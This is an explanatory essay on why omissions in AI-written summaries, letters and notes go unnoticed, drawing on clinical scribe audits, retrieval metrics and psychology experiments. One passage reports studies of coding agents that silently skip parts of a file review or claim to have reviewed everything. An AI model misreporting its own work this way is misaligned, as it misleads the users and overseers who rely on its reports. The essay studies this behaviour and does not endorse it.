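# Errors of omission in AI-completed tasks: why users may not notice what is missing

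## What an error of omission is and why nothing in the output shows it

A piece of work has an error of omission when it lacks something the task required, and an error of commission when it includes something false, altered or unsupported. Large language models make both kinds of error when people ask them to summarise a record, draft a letter or write a program. The best-known error of commission is hallucination, in which the model invents a statement.

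Suppose a teacher asks a model for a letter to parents about a school trip and lists ten things it must contain, including the departure time, the payment deadline and a consent form to sign and return. The model writes a friendly, well-organised letter in which every sentence is true, but it leaves out the payment deadline and the consent form. If the letter had given the departure time as 9:00 instead of the teacher's 8:00, that would be an error of commission, and she could catch it by reading that line. She can't catch the missing consent form this way, because no line in the letter mentions it.

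Psychology and automation research use similar terms differently. In psychology, "omission bias" is the tendency to judge harm caused by acting as morally worse than equal harm that follows from doing nothing. In one well-known scenario, a tennis player either recommends a dish to which his opponent is allergic or says nothing while the opponent orders it, and most people judge the recommendation more harshly. This bias has no bearing on whether anyone notices a gap in a letter. In research on automation such as autopilots, alarms and clinical decision aids, an "omission error" is a human's failure to act because the aid they relied on didn't signal a problem. In that sense, the teacher makes the omission error when she sends the letter, even though it was the model that left out the form. A "commission error" is following the aid's bad advice.

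### Four kinds of missing material

A summary can leave out information from its source. The teacher pastes in the activity centre's booking confirmation, and the model's summary leaves out that children under 1.2 metres may not use the climbing wall. Much of the research on such omissions concerns AI scribes, programs that draft a clinical note from a recorded consultation. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) defines an omission as information that the consultation established but the note fails to record. Lost detail can also count as an omission, since a true statement may lack something a doctor needs, such as the dose of a drug. The grading instructions in *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding* (2025) treat "antibiotic given" as an omission where the record names the drug, the dose and the interval.

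A model can leave an instruction unfulfilled, as in the trip letter. *When Instructions Multiply* (2025) reports that models follow single instructions fairly well but are less likely to follow all of them as the number rises. Some of this decline is arithmetic. If a model meets each of ten requirements with probability 0.95, and the misses are independent, it meets all ten only about 60 percent of the time (0.95^10). *Instruction Capacity* (2026) describes a test set with up to 20 criteria per dialogue, in which an answer counts only if it satisfies every one. The trip letter would score zero under that rule, but 80 percent if the criteria were averaged. Such scores are at best a rough guide to omission, because they also count visible failures that leave nothing out, such as a letter that runs to 300 words when the teacher asked for 150.

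A reply can also omit needed content that nobody asked for. The teacher's list did not include a request that parents report allergies and medicines, but an experienced colleague would have added one. In *Disentangling Prompt Element Level Risk Factors for Hallucinations and Omissions*, Ni, Qadir and colleagues (2026) studied replies to mental-health questions and counted as an omission any missing safety guidance that a person could reasonably expect, "even when not explicitly requested". In their example, a reply to a message about self-harm gives no crisis resources. They call this a silent failure because the reply can still read as coherent and kind. It is hard to decide how broad the category should be. A prompt for a model judge in *Blending Human and LLM Expertise to Detect Hallucinations and Omissions* (2026) also lists missing caveats, counterpoints and alternative perspectives,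 and by that standard a critic could find an omission in almost any reply.

Finally, a model can do part of the work and not say so. The teacher asks it to check 40 returned consent forms; it opens 25 and reports the problems in those, without mentioning the other 15. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, gave file-review tasks to coding agents, models that carry out multi-step work with tools, and compared each final response with the log of what the agent had opened. They sorted the incomplete reviews into admissions (the agent disclosed the gap), omissions (it left the gap undisclosed) and explicit overclaims (it claimed a full review). An explicit overclaim adds an error of commission to the omission, but unlike a silent omission, it gives the user a false statement that could be checked against the log. Yang, He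 and colleagues (2026) note in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, however, that developers rarely follow each action, so the agent's report often becomes their main account of what it did.

A reply that breaks off in mid-sentence is more obviously incomplete, because the reader can see where the text stops. So it seems right that *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding* puts truncated or unfinished responses in a separate category.

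### Missing compared with what

Nothing is missing from a text except by comparison with what should be there. The cleanest statement of this comes from a paper about video. *Online Mistake Detection in Instruction-Conditioned Procedural Video* (2026) deals with software that watches a person follow a set of steps and flags mistakes. A step done wrongly occupies some stretch of the video, whereas a skipped step occupies none. The software therefore takes the list of required steps, removes every step it observed, and reports what remains:

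omitted steps = {1, …, K} \ observed steps

where K is the number of steps in the instructions. It settles the answer only at the end of the video, since a late step is not an omitted one. Take away the list and there is nothing to subtract from.

The teacher wrote the list for the trip letter, but nobody has written one for most summaries. In *Dont ignore omissions!*, a post on evaluating machine-written text, Reiter points out that a summary only has to include what its purpose requires, and that unimportant material may make it less useful. A summary of the booking confirmation for parents can rightly leave out the centre's cancellation terms and the directions for coach drivers. It may leave out four fifths of the document without omitting anything parents need.

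People and models do not readily agree on what the purpose requires. When Fox and colleagues had two frontier models grade the importance of the same clinical details, their agreement had a Cohen's kappa of 0.177, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement reached 0.662 with a written rubric, but the pair of models and the set of details had also changed. Whether a fact is present in a note is also a matter of degree. The reference notes stated 32 percent of the facts in more than one place, and 44 percent of attempts to remove a fact completely failed the check, mostly because the fact remained elsewhere or the note no longer read naturally. Any figure for how often models omit things therefore depends on who wrote the list of required items, how long it was, and what counted as covering an item.

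### What it costs to check

If a reader has an 18-sentence summary of a 120-sentence record, she can check for false content by looking up each summary sentence in the record, which takes 18 look-ups. To find missing content, she has to go through the record and judge whether each sentence matters and whether the summary covers it, which takes 120 judgements. At an arbitrary 20 seconds for each look-up or judgement, the first check takes 6 minutes and the second takes 40.

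| | Record of 120 sentences | Record of 1,200 sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Look-ups for false content (18-sentence summary) | 18 (6 minutes) | 18 (6 minutes) |
| Judgements for missing content | 120 (40 minutes) | 1,200 (6 hours 40 minutes) |

Checking a summary for false content takes more work the longer the summary is. Checking for missing content means reading the whole record, however long it is, and the reader asked for a summary to avoid doing that.

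The calculation slightly understates the work of looking up each statement. To be sure that a sentence has no support, a reader may have to search the whole record, which takes longer when the record is longer. But she knows what she is searching for. She can type a name or a dose into a search box, and many tools link each statement to its source. To find an omission, she has to judge which of the 120 sentences matter, and a search box can't do that for her.

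With a ready-made list of what her letter should contain, the teacher can check ten items in under a minute. How hard an omission is to find depends on where that list is. If the model missed an instruction, the list is in the prompt. If it left out source content, the reader has to make the list herself by reading the source. If it left out something nobody asked for, only someone who knows about school trips could supply the list. If it did only part of the work and didn't disclose this, the list is in a log of the model's actions that most users never open.

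*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) formalizes the asymmetry for a drafted list that should contain every valid answer to a question. A reviewer with a perfect oracle, which tells her whether any item she names belongs on the list, can find every wrong entry by asking about each listed item. But to find a missing item, she must first think of it herself, which is the job the draft was supposed to do. Two possible versions of the correct list can also agree on everything in the draft and differ only on items outside it. Unless she names one of the items on which they differ, the oracle's answers are the same in both cases, and she can't tell which version is correct.

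Chen and colleagues say their result shows that a reviewer with a limited number of questions cannot certify that nothing is missing, not that she cannot notice a gap. For example, if the teacher remembers listing ten things and finds eight in the letter, she knows that two are missing before she knows which. Their experiments also tested models, not people, as reviewers. Fox and colleagues cite an earlier study with planted errors in which physicians caught omissions about as often as objective errors, so a check that takes more work in theory need not fail more often in practice.

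### Precision and recall

Information retrieval, the study of search systems, has a measure for each of these two faults. Precision is the share of retrieved documents that are relevant, and recall is the share of all relevant documents that are retrieved. Blair and Maron (1985) used both in a study of document search for a large corporate lawsuit. The lawyers had said they needed a recall of at least 75 percent. They got about 20 percent on average, but believed they were getting most of the relevant documents. They were professionals working on their own case, and most of the documents they retrieved were relevant.

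Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, carry the measures over to text written by models:

factual precision = supported claims in the text / all claims in the text

factual recall = required facts that the text covers / all required facts

The trip letter has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.8. Because some facts matter more than others, Jafari and colleagues also compute a weighted recall, which divides the total weight of the covered facts by the total weight of all the required ones. If the two missing facts, the deadline and the consent form, have a weight of 1 each and the other eight have 0.5 each, the letter's weighted recall is 4/6, or about 0.67. In their method, models draw the required facts from retrieved documents and rate their importance, so any mistakes in that list affect the recall figure. Measuring precision doesn't require such a list, which is probably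 one reason researchers measure it more. *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (2026) describes work on recall as a "thinner thread" beside the work on precision. Reiter searched the papers of ACL 2025, a leading conference on language technology, and got 96 hits for "hallucination" and none for "omission". This quick search would miss authors who write "recall" or "coverage", but vocabulary alone is unlikely to explain the difference.

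In *Retrieval, not hallucinations, will be the limiting factor*, a perspective article on clinical tools that search a patient's record before they write, Roberts, Bedrick and colleagues (2026) argue that recall errors, in which relevant facts are missed, "are likely to go undetected". The usual remedy for a false statement is to link it to its source so that the clinician can check it, though they concede that clinicians often don't. A missing fact has no such link. The clinician sees the same note whether the search failed to find the fact or the model received it and left it out. The only complete check is to read the full record, which defeats the purpose of the tool. In a large enough record, nobody knows how many relevant facts exist, so nobody can compute recall exactly.

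That argument is based on how the tools work. Roberts and colleagues admit that they know of no large-scale study of what recall errors do in clinical use, which they attribute to the same difficulty of measuring recall. They offer only slight evidence about people. In an ongoing interview study by the lead author, all eight clinicians interviewed so far raised hallucinations as a concern, but none had given serious thought to missing information until the interviewer brought it up. All eight then agreed that it was a significant concern. The interviews don't show whether these clinicians would have missed an omission in a note about their own patient.

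### Three proposed causes

Suppose the teacher sends the letter without the consent form. There are three common explanations, and an experiment could test each one.

She may have assumed the letter was complete because it looked complete. On this account, people don't look for gaps because they expect the work to be complete. They should then miss more gaps when the model's output includes a claim that it has covered everything, and find more when they are warned that something may be missing.

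She may instead have been in a hurry. With six minutes for the 120-sentence record, a sensible reader does the 18 look-ups and skips the 120 judgements. If so, readers given less time should miss more omissions, with a smaller effect on how many false statements they catch, and a reader with ample time should find most of the omissions.

Or this may have been her first school trip, and she didn't know what such a letter needs. If unfamiliarity is the reason, people who know the subject should find more gaps than people who don't. Their advantage should be largest for content nobody asked for, because only they know it belongs there, and should nearly disappear when both groups have the ten requirements in front of them.

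The three explanations can overlap, and field observations will seldom separate them, since a busy newcomer who trusts the tool fits all three. An alternative explanation is what psychologists call omission neglect: people may be poor at noticing what they have not been given, even when they are careful, unhurried and well informed. If omission neglect accounts for most of the failures, more time and expertise will help less than the other explanations suggest.

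## Audits: how often models leave things out

The three explanations all depend on models leaving things out often enough to matter. Researchers check this with audits, comparing a model's output with its source and counting what is missing. Most of the audits concern clinical notes. *CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a paper on flagging errors in medical summaries, cites published omission rates from 3–4 percent to 47 percent. Much of that spread has little to do with how good the models were.

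### Sentences or documents

The low figure comes from *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025). The researchers tested 18 set-ups in which a model wrote a clinical note from a consultation, and had doctors label 12,999 note sentences. The doctors found hallucinations in 1.47 percent of note sentences and omissions in 3.45 percent of transcript sentences. Most of the researchers work at Tortus AI, a London company with a commercial interest in such notes.

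*Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Williams, Bains and colleagues, 2025) found that 47 of 100 discharge summaries written by GPT-4 left out something clinically relevant, a high rate among such audits. GPT-4 wrote each summary from the notes of a randomly chosen emergency visit in San Francisco, and two emergency-medicine residents compared every summary with its notes. The study used a June 2023 version of GPT-4, so the result is out of date, though later papers still cite it.

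Asgari and colleagues counted sentences, while Williams and colleagues counted documents with at least one omission. A longer source gives a model more chances to lose something. If a model omits each source sentence with probability p, independently of the others, the share of documents with at least one omission is

1 − (1 − p)^n

where n is the number of sentences in the source. For a conversation of 52 sentences, the average in one of the datasets that Bedi and colleagues used, 3.45 percent per sentence gives 84 percent of documents. Going the other way, suppose the emergency notes, which typically ran to about 800 words, had 50 sentences each. Then 47 percent of documents corresponds to only 1.3 percent of sentences. On this rough conversion, the study with the alarming figure found the lower rate. Real omissions probably cluster in difficult documents, which would make the conversion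 less extreme, and the two sets of judges may not have agreed on what counts. But nobody should read the two figures as meaning that one system was about fourteen times worse than the other.

The first study's two percentages are also easy to misread, because the omission rate is a share of transcript sentences, while the hallucination rate is a share of note sentences. Dividing one by the other gives a little over two omissions for every hallucination, but transcripts are longer than notes. If a transcript has 1.8 times as many sentences as its note, the ratio is about four to one.

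### How much a missing detail has to matter

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) report a larger and more recent audit in *One note in three*, the companion to their paper on model judges. They ran 142 consultations through three commercial AI scribes, mostly in August 2026, and got 565 notes. No real patients took part. Some of the consultations came from existing research collections, and the researchers wrote the others.

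In the first stage, Claude Opus 5 read every note twelve times, looking for one kind of error on each of eleven passes and for any error on the twelfth. It proposed 13,678 errors and rated 5,898 of them important enough for the second stage, in which two models from different companies tried to refute each one and a third settled disagreements. This left 618 errors, of which 143 (23.1 percent) were omissions. At least one omission was found in 15.4 percent of the notes.

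Fox and colleagues tested how far these figures depend on the instruction to refute. They took 115 of the notes, with 1,295 proposed errors, and gave one of the refuting models a lenient instruction to keep anything that a reasonable reviewer would want corrected before the note entered the record, even if the point was minor or arguable. The model upheld 79.0 percent of the proposed errors under this instruction, compared with 9.3 percent under the strict one. The share of notes with an error of any kind rose from 27.8 to 96.5 percent.

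Their figures work out to about 0.3 omissions per note under the full strict panel and 2.5 under the lenient standard. These counts include some duplicates because two passes could report the same omission. Both standards were applied to the same notes and the same proposed errors, but the number of omissions differed by a factor of nine.

Under the strict standard, the panel upheld 24.6 percent of the proposed fabrications but only 6.1 percent of the proposed omissions. This is roughly what one would expect, since it is harder to decide whether content is missing than whether it is false. If the panel had upheld omissions at the same rate as fabrications, omissions would have been the largest class of error in the audit.

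Fox and colleagues had a model re-read 40 of the rejected omissions to see why the panel had turned them down:

| Reason for rejecting the proposed omission | Number of 40 |
|---|---|
| The detail was not important enough | 17 |
| The detail appeared elsewhere in the note | 10 |
| A note of this kind did not need it | 9 |
| The panel was wrong to reject it | 3 |
| The transcript never contained the detail | 1 |

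The ten details that appeared elsewhere are hard to classify. A doctor who looks for an allergy under "Allergies" may not find it in the middle of the patient's history. Some annotation schemes would count such details as missing, but the panel counted them as present. A small pilot of the same check found no such cases among 15 rejections, so their share is uncertain.

Doctors seem to apply a standard nearer the lenient one. Two clinicians reviewed a total of 13 proposed errors, of various kinds, that the panel had rated important and then rejected. Without knowing the panel's verdicts, they judged all 13 genuine. They also accepted nearly everything else the researchers showed them, so they may have been inclined to agree. But 15.4 percent of notes looks like a low estimate for these products. Fox and colleagues compare that figure with a pilot study by Taylor and colleagues, in which physicians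 reviewed 356 of their own AI-drafted notes and reported accidental omissions in 18 percent. The two figures are close, but the methods differ greatly, and Taylor and colleagues thought theirs was probably an undercount.

### Omissions rise with compression

Bedi and colleagues measured omissions across five datasets in which the summaries ranged from over half the length of the source to less than a tenth. Llama 3.3, a slightly dated open model from late 2024, wrote the summaries. GPT-5 labelled each source sentence by whether it was important, using a human-written summary as a guide, and whether Llama's summary covered it. An important sentence that wasn't covered counted as an omission.

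| What the model summarised | Average source length (sentences) | Compression | Hallucination rate | Omission rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiology findings | 7.9 | 1.6× | 6.6% | 9.3% |
| Doctor–patient conversations | 52.0 | 1.8× | 4.4% | 11.4% |
| Records of a hospital stay | 115.3 | 6.7× | 6.1% | 48.6% |
| Multiple notes, for a discharge summary | 358.5 | 10.0× | 8.5% | 61.0% |
| Biomedical articles | 169.3 | 12.9× | 4.4% | 43.5% |

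The omission rate is about 9 to 11 percent in the two lightly compressed datasets and 44 to 61 percent in the three heavily compressed ones, while the hallucination rate stays between 4 and 9 percent in all five. A person who has learned from short summaries that a tool seldom invents things may find the same with long records, and have no warning that it now leaves out much more.

Compression can't be the only factor, because the model compressed the biomedical articles most yet omitted less from them than from the hospital records. The datasets also differ in length and subject, and nobody varied compression while holding the rest fixed.

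The highest figure is also questionable. If the rate is a share of all source sentences, as the definition suggests, about 219 important sentences (61 percent of 358.5) were missing from a summary of roughly 36 sentences. Each summary sentence would have had to cover six more source sentences to include them. Either the summaries were much too short for their purpose or GPT-5 labeled too many sentences important. Bedi and colleagues compared its labels with those of two clinicians on 46 documents, using F1 scores, which combine precision and recall and equal 1 for perfect agreement. For omissions, GPT-5 scored 0.80 against the clinicians on hospital stays and 0.66 on conversations, while the clinicians scored 0.85 and 0.72 against each other. So GPT-5 agreed with the clinicians almost as well as they did with each other on those two datasets, which did not include the discharge records.

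Asking for a longer summary doesn't reliably prevent omissions. In the San Francisco study, GPT-3.5's summaries were longer than GPT-4's (a median of about 370 words against 235), but slightly more of them omitted something relevant (50 percent against 47 percent).

### Omissions compared with other errors

Several audits report omissions as a share of all errors, and in most of them omissions are the majority. In *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care*, Draper, Cox and colleagues (2025) played recordings of eight acted consultations to seven commercial scribes between August 2024 and January 2025, then compared each note by hand with a human-checked transcript. Omissions made up 83.8 percent of the errors, factual inaccuracies 8.3 percent and hallucinations 7.8 percent. The median number of omissions per consultation ranged from one for the best products to six for the worst. Given the testing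 dates, these results describe an earlier generation of products.

Fox and colleagues report that omissions made up 23.1 percent of errors in their own audit, compared with 54 to 86 percent in other human audits they collected. Part of this spread reflects real differences between products, since one of those audits found shares of 83 and 54 percent for two products that the same reviewers judged by the same standard. But the share of errors that are omissions is a poor guide to how much a tool leaves out, because it also depends on how many other mistakes the tool makes. Suppose a scribe makes ten omissions and ten other errors, so its share is 50 percent. If a new version makes the same ten omissions but only two other errors, the share rises to 83 percent, even though the tool has improved and leaves out as much as before.

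Most of the omissions in these counts were minor. Draper and colleagues asked four doctors to rate every error from 1 (not relevant) to 5 (fatal). Only 5.3 percent of the omissions averaged 4 or more, compared with 18.8 percent of the hallucinations (invented statements) and 17.6 percent of the inaccuracies. But omissions were so common that they still made up 60 percent of the errors rated this serious.

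Williams and colleagues got a different ordering. An attending physician scored each GPT-4 error for potential harm from 0 to 7, and the averages were low for both omissions (0.67) and hallucinations (0.42). The difference from the scribe study may have come from what each group counted. Draper and colleagues counted any clinical detail from the conversation that the note lacked, whereas the San Francisco residents counted only omissions they considered relevant, which excluded trivial ones. Many of the hallucinations were also artefacts of the study, because GPT-4 filled in words the hospital had blacked out to protect patients' privacy.

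Of the omissions the residents described, thirteen concerned abnormal findings from the physical examination, such as a heart murmur or a cut on the left side. Eight concerned scans or X-rays, and one summary left out every radiology result. Another didn't mention a possible paracetamol overdose. The physician thought two omissions could have caused permanent harm. One summary left out that staff had activated the hospital's stroke protocol, and the other left out a measurement of pressure inside the eye. The worst error was a hallucination that attributed a patient's vertigo to a stroke when the diagnosis was migraine.

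Kahl, Frieden and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, collected comments from ten physicians on 147 summaries of recent patient records, written by a tool in the hospital's record system. The physicians made 71 positive remarks and complained 46 times of missing information and 5 times of hallucinations or other false statements. The test took place in August and September 2024, before the hospital deployed the tool, and used the original GPT-4 of March 2023, so these results are also dated.

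Forty-six complaints about 147 summaries can't be read as an omission rate, because the physicians commented on whatever they chose, nobody checked the summaries systematically against the records, and doctors can only report gaps they notice. Experiments with known gaps can test whether reviewers usually notice them. The nine-to-one ratio does show that these doctors thought omissions were worth mentioning. Some of them marked a summary as good on the vendor's required form and then pointed out in the comment box what it lacked, so the form alone would not have revealed the omissions.

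### Advice that leaves out what the person needs

When someone asks for advice, the source may not contain what the answer should include. A recommendation can repeat every fact in a medical record correctly and still fail to suggest a test the patient needs. Reiter describes the NOHARM study by Wu and colleagues (2025), which evaluated models' recommendations for 100 real medical cases. By his account, the models gave responses that could cause serious harm in 23 percent of cases, and 76 percent of these were omissions. That figure is harder to dismiss than a share of all errors because it excludes harmless omissions.

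Ni and colleagues tested Llama 3.3 on giving mental-health advice to the public. They sent it 2,075 constructed messages, and three annotators judged each reply, with senior experts resolving disagreements. They found that 13.2 percent of replies omitted something a person could reasonably expect, and 6.5 percent contained a hallucination.

Omission rates varied widely by topic. Of the 163 messages about crisis and suicidality, 36.2 percent got a reply with an omission, the highest rate of any topic, but only 4.3 percent got one with a hallucination. For questions about specific medicines, the rates were 13.2 percent for omissions and 10.9 percent for hallucinations. Anyone who checked only for false statements would have rated the crisis replies among the safer ones. The definition of an omission probably contributes to the high rate for crisis messages, since a reply about suicide is expected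 to include emergency contacts and a reply about insurance isn't. People outside the study would expect those contacts too, so the high rate is not only a product of the definition.

### Where the gaps come from

Sometimes the model never received the missing information. The chart tool that Kahl and colleagues tested could handle only 8,192 tokens, or word fragments, including its own output. When a patient's notes were long, the physicians could fit in only a few, and 27 of their comments concerned this limit. Newer models can take in far more text, so this cause should now be less common. Similarly, scribes can only record what reaches the microphone. Fox and colleagues cite a simulated study of medication histories in which adding video to the audio removed almost all the omissions, presumably because video can show a label that nobody reads aloud.

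A bigger input limit won't help when the model had the information but didn't use it. One physician complained that a summary left out the patient's ongoing assessment for a kidney transplant, which was mentioned in one of the summarised notes. Kahl and colleagues suspect that the tool's single fixed prompt contributed to the problem, because emergency doctors and family doctors need different information from the same record. They didn't test another prompt. In the San Francisco study, GPT-4's prompt included an instruction not to add anything that wasn't in the note, but no comparable warning about leaving things out.

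Product design is the best-supported cause in the scribe census. One of the three scribes repeatedly left out the clinician's spoken diagnosis. In one consultation, the clinician told the patient that the symptoms suggested gastroenteritis, and the note included the resulting advice but not the diagnosis. Fox and colleagues found this fault in 22 consultations and in both of the product's note templates, but found no such omissions in the other two scribes' notes. If the conversations had been the cause, the other scribes should have omitted diagnoses too. The researchers conclude that the product's note format is at fault, though they couldn't see inside the product to confirm it.

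Draper and colleagues also noticed that each product tended to write notes of about the same length whatever the consultation, so an 11-minute conversation about diarrhoea got roughly as many words as a 5-minute one about headaches. Across the notes, length had only a weak correlation with the total number of errors (0.12, where 0 means no correlation), which could easily be due to chance. The content of the consultation seems to have mattered more. The median note on a rash, where the clinician was unsure of the diagnosis and ordered tests, had five errors, while the median note on the headaches, where the diagnosis and plan were clear, had none. With only one recording of each scenario, the researchers could only guess at why the error counts differed.

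Models may omit some kinds of content more often than others. Draper and colleagues advise clinicians to check particularly for missing psychosocial details and medicines. *Patient-Centered Summarization Framework for AI Clinical Summarization* (2026) reports that models did poorly at capturing personal and emotional information and what patients value, probably because their medical training data are mostly about biology and disease. This explanation is plausible, but the study didn't test it, since it compared summaries without varying the training data.

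The way a person writes may also matter. Ni and colleagues paired messages whose replies had an omission with similar messages whose replies did not, matching them on topic, tone and the user's background. In the 135 pairs, the description of the person's situation averaged 21.6 words where the reply had an omission and 12.9 where it didn't. The descriptions in the messages with incomplete replies also used more complex language, and their pronouns were more often ambiguous. The user's age, gender and other background details made no detectable difference. Because the study compared different messages, it can't prove that length causes omissions, but it suggests that people don't get a more complete answer by explaining more of their circumstances.

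### Do people leave out less?

A model's omission rate means little without some idea of what a person would have left out, and the audits provide little evidence on this. The scribe census had no clinician-written notes for comparison. Asgari and colleagues say that refining their prompts and workflow brought major errors below previously reported rates for human note-taking, but those rates come from other studies, which may have used different standards.

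*Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries* (Shemtob, Nouri and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4 against doctors in the winter of 2023–24. Seven British general practitioners wrote 70 fictional patient records. For each record, GPT-4 and a doctor who hadn't written it each produced a summary of about 100 words from the same instructions, and three other doctors rated both. The raters preferred the doctors' summaries overall, by 7.39 to 7.00 out of 10, but rated GPT-4's higher for not omitting important information.

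GPT-4 may have achieved this partly by being less selective. The raters agreed that a summary was free of superfluous material in 91.9 percent of cases for the doctors and 40.5 percent for GPT-4. The result isn't entirely consistent, since the doctors' summaries also scored slightly higher for including relevant information. The blinding was also weak, because the raters correctly guessed who had written a summary about 90 percent of the time.

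By contrast, *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes* (2024) reported that the model's notes were rated less complete than physicians' notes, averaging 4.00 out of 5 against 4.16. Although the averages were close, 8 percent of the ratings for the model's notes were a 2, compared with 2 percent for the physicians' notes. The occasional badly incomplete note may matter more than the average to someone taking over a patient's care.

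Human notes also do badly against a strict standard. In their paper on model judges, Fox and colleagues used models to compare 98 clinician-written notes from two public collections with the transcripts of the consultations, and found at least one material discrepancy in every note. In the British collection of 53 notes, 574 of the 1,030 discrepancies of all grades were missing facts, about 11 per note. Many of these must be details that a sensible clinician would leave out, and the researchers say that their benchmark demands more completeness than a clinician would aim for. The figure of 11 therefore can't be fairly compared with the much lower counts in the scribe census unless both kinds of note go through the same audit.

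### Fewer counts outside medicine

Most of this evidence comes from medicine, partly because medicine has sources to check against and people who are used to auditing records. Reiter argues that researchers in language technology have also lost interest in the subject. Besides the ACL 2025 papers, he searched those from EMNLP 2025, another leading conference in the field, where he found 64 papers on hallucination and 1 on omission. In a copy of the field's main paper archive from early 2024, papers on hallucination outnumbered those on omission by only about five to one. Hallucination became a fashionable topic in those years, so the higher ratio doesn't mean that work on omissions stopped.

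He points to reports of serious omissions in machine translation, weather forecasts and risk reports, and of programming assistants writing code without safety checks. A company working with one of his students on a legal task considers omissions its biggest problem. But medicine is the only field where he knows of papers claiming that omissions are a bigger problem than hallucinations.

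## Psychology experiments on noticing what is absent

An audit of discharge summaries can count missing findings, but it can't show whether the receiving doctor would notice they were missing. Psychologists were studying how people respond to missing information decades before AI models could write summaries. Their materials included chest X-rays, product descriptions, a diagram of car faults and an article about a school. In most of these experiments, people treated the information they saw as nearly complete.

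### A diagram with missing branches

Engineers use fault trees to diagram the ways a system can fail, with a branch for each group of causes. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) used one for a car that fails to start and varied how the diagram presented the causes. In the best-known comparison, they removed whole branches to see whether people would allow for the missing ones. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980), a chapter on how people judge risks, gives the instructions and the main results.

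The full diagram had six named branches (the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition system, the engine, and mischief such as vandalism) and a seventh labeled "all other problems". Each participant imagined 100 trips delayed because a car wouldn't start, and estimated how many of the delays each branch caused. Ninety-three college students saw the full diagram, another 29 saw a version without the starting, ignition and mischief branches, and 26 saw one without the battery, fuel and engine branches. Every group read that the named categories "probably don't cover all possibilities", and that the last branch was included for this reason.

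Removing a branch from a diagram doesn't stop cars from developing that fault, so the missing share should move to "all other problems". The students with the full diagram attributed 39.0 percent of failures to starting, ignition and mischief together, and 7.8 percent to other problems. Students who couldn't see those three branches should therefore have attributed 46.8 percent to other problems. They attributed 14.0 percent. The share of the missing probability that moved is

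share moved = (other with branches missing − other with full diagram) / share of the missing branches in the full diagram

which here is (14.0 − 7.8) / 39.0, or 16 percent. The students who lost the battery, fuel and engine branches did a little better and moved 28 percent.

| | Students, no starting, ignition or mischief | Students, no battery, fuel or engine | Mechanics, no starting, ignition or mischief |
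|---|---|---|---|
| "All other problems" with the full diagram | 7.8% | 7.8% | 6.0% |
| Correct figure with branches missing | 46.8% | 61.1% | 44.1% |
| Figure if people ignored the missing branches | 12.8% | 16.7% | 9.7% |
| Figure people gave | 14.0% | 22.7% | 21.5% |
| Share moved | 16% | 28% | 41% |

Someone who ignored the missing branches, which included starter motor and spark plug failures, would scale up the visible ones to total 100 percent and keep their proportions the same. That would give 43.2 percent for the battery, 31.6 for fuel and 12.4 for the engine. The first group of students came very close, with averages of 43.2, 30.9 and 11.6. The other students may have done better because their missing branches included the battery, a cause that most drivers know about, but nobody tested this.

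A second study repeated the result and also found that people who saw a diagram with missing branches judged a car's overall chance of failing to start to be lower. If the same happens with written summaries, a reader whose summary leaves out two of a project's five risks may think the project is safer than they would if it listed all five.

### Mechanics and the same diagram

The researchers also tested professional car mechanics with an average of about 15 years of experience. Thirteen saw the full diagram and 16 saw the one without the starting, ignition and mischief branches. Slovic and colleagues write that the mechanics were almost as insensitive to the missing branches as lay people.

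The averages suggest that the mechanics did better than that. They moved 41 percent of the missing share, while the students moved 16 percent for the same diagram. The mechanics' figure for other problems was more than twice what it would have been if they had ignored the missing branches. They seem to have noticed that something was missing but allowed for less than half of it. The groups were small, so the 41 percent is only a rough estimate, but later work found a similar pattern. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* reports that missing branches biased people who knew more about a subject less than people who knew less, though the more knowledgeable people also failed to adjust fully.

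### Why so little probability moved

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, consider three explanations, which they call availability, ambiguity and credibility. Availability means that people judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, and a cause that isn't on the page comes to mind less easily. Ambiguity means that the categories have unclear edges, so a student who thinks of a faulty starter switch and sees no branch for it may count it under the battery. Credibility means that people may assume whoever drew the diagram included everything important.

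Ambiguity doesn't explain the students' averages very well. Starting and ignition faults are mostly electrical, so if students had counted them under a visible branch, the battery's share should have risen much more than the fuel system's. It rose by 64 percent, only slightly more than the fuel system's 60 percent.

The credibility explanation is harder to rule out, and it is the closest to the expectation of completion. The instructions described the list as probably incomplete, but the named branches as "major deficiencies". A student who believed the second description had a good reason to keep "all other problems" small, because anything left out would presumably be minor. We can't tell from the averages whether the students forgot about ignition or trusted the diagram to include it if it mattered.

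Support theory, which Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler developed in the 1990s, is a more general explanation. According to the theory, people assign probabilities to descriptions of events, and a more detailed description usually seems more likely. "Death due to an accident" covers the same deaths as "death due to traffic accident, drowning, electrocution, or any other accident", but people tend to give the longer description a higher probability. People underestimate the probability of "all other problems" because the phrase doesn't name any specific problem. Similarly, the teacher who wonders whether anything else is missing from her trip letter is likely to take the possibility more seriously if she asks herself about a consent form.

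Availability also seems to affect judgment outside the laboratory, where newspapers select which deaths people read about. In alternate months of one year, two American newspapers together reported 486 deaths from homicide and one from diabetes. Diabetes killed about twice as many Americans as homicide at the time, but participants in studies by Slovic and colleagues thought homicide killed more people. Across 41 causes of death, participants' estimates closely followed newspaper coverage, even after the researchers controlled for the true death rates. Slovic and colleagues point out that this correlation doesn't prove that newspapers caused the errors, since editors may also print what readers already think is important.

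### Learning from what isn't there

The car diagram experiment tested people's estimates only once. Experiments on learning suggest that regular users of an AI tool will be slow to learn from experience what an incomplete answer looks like.

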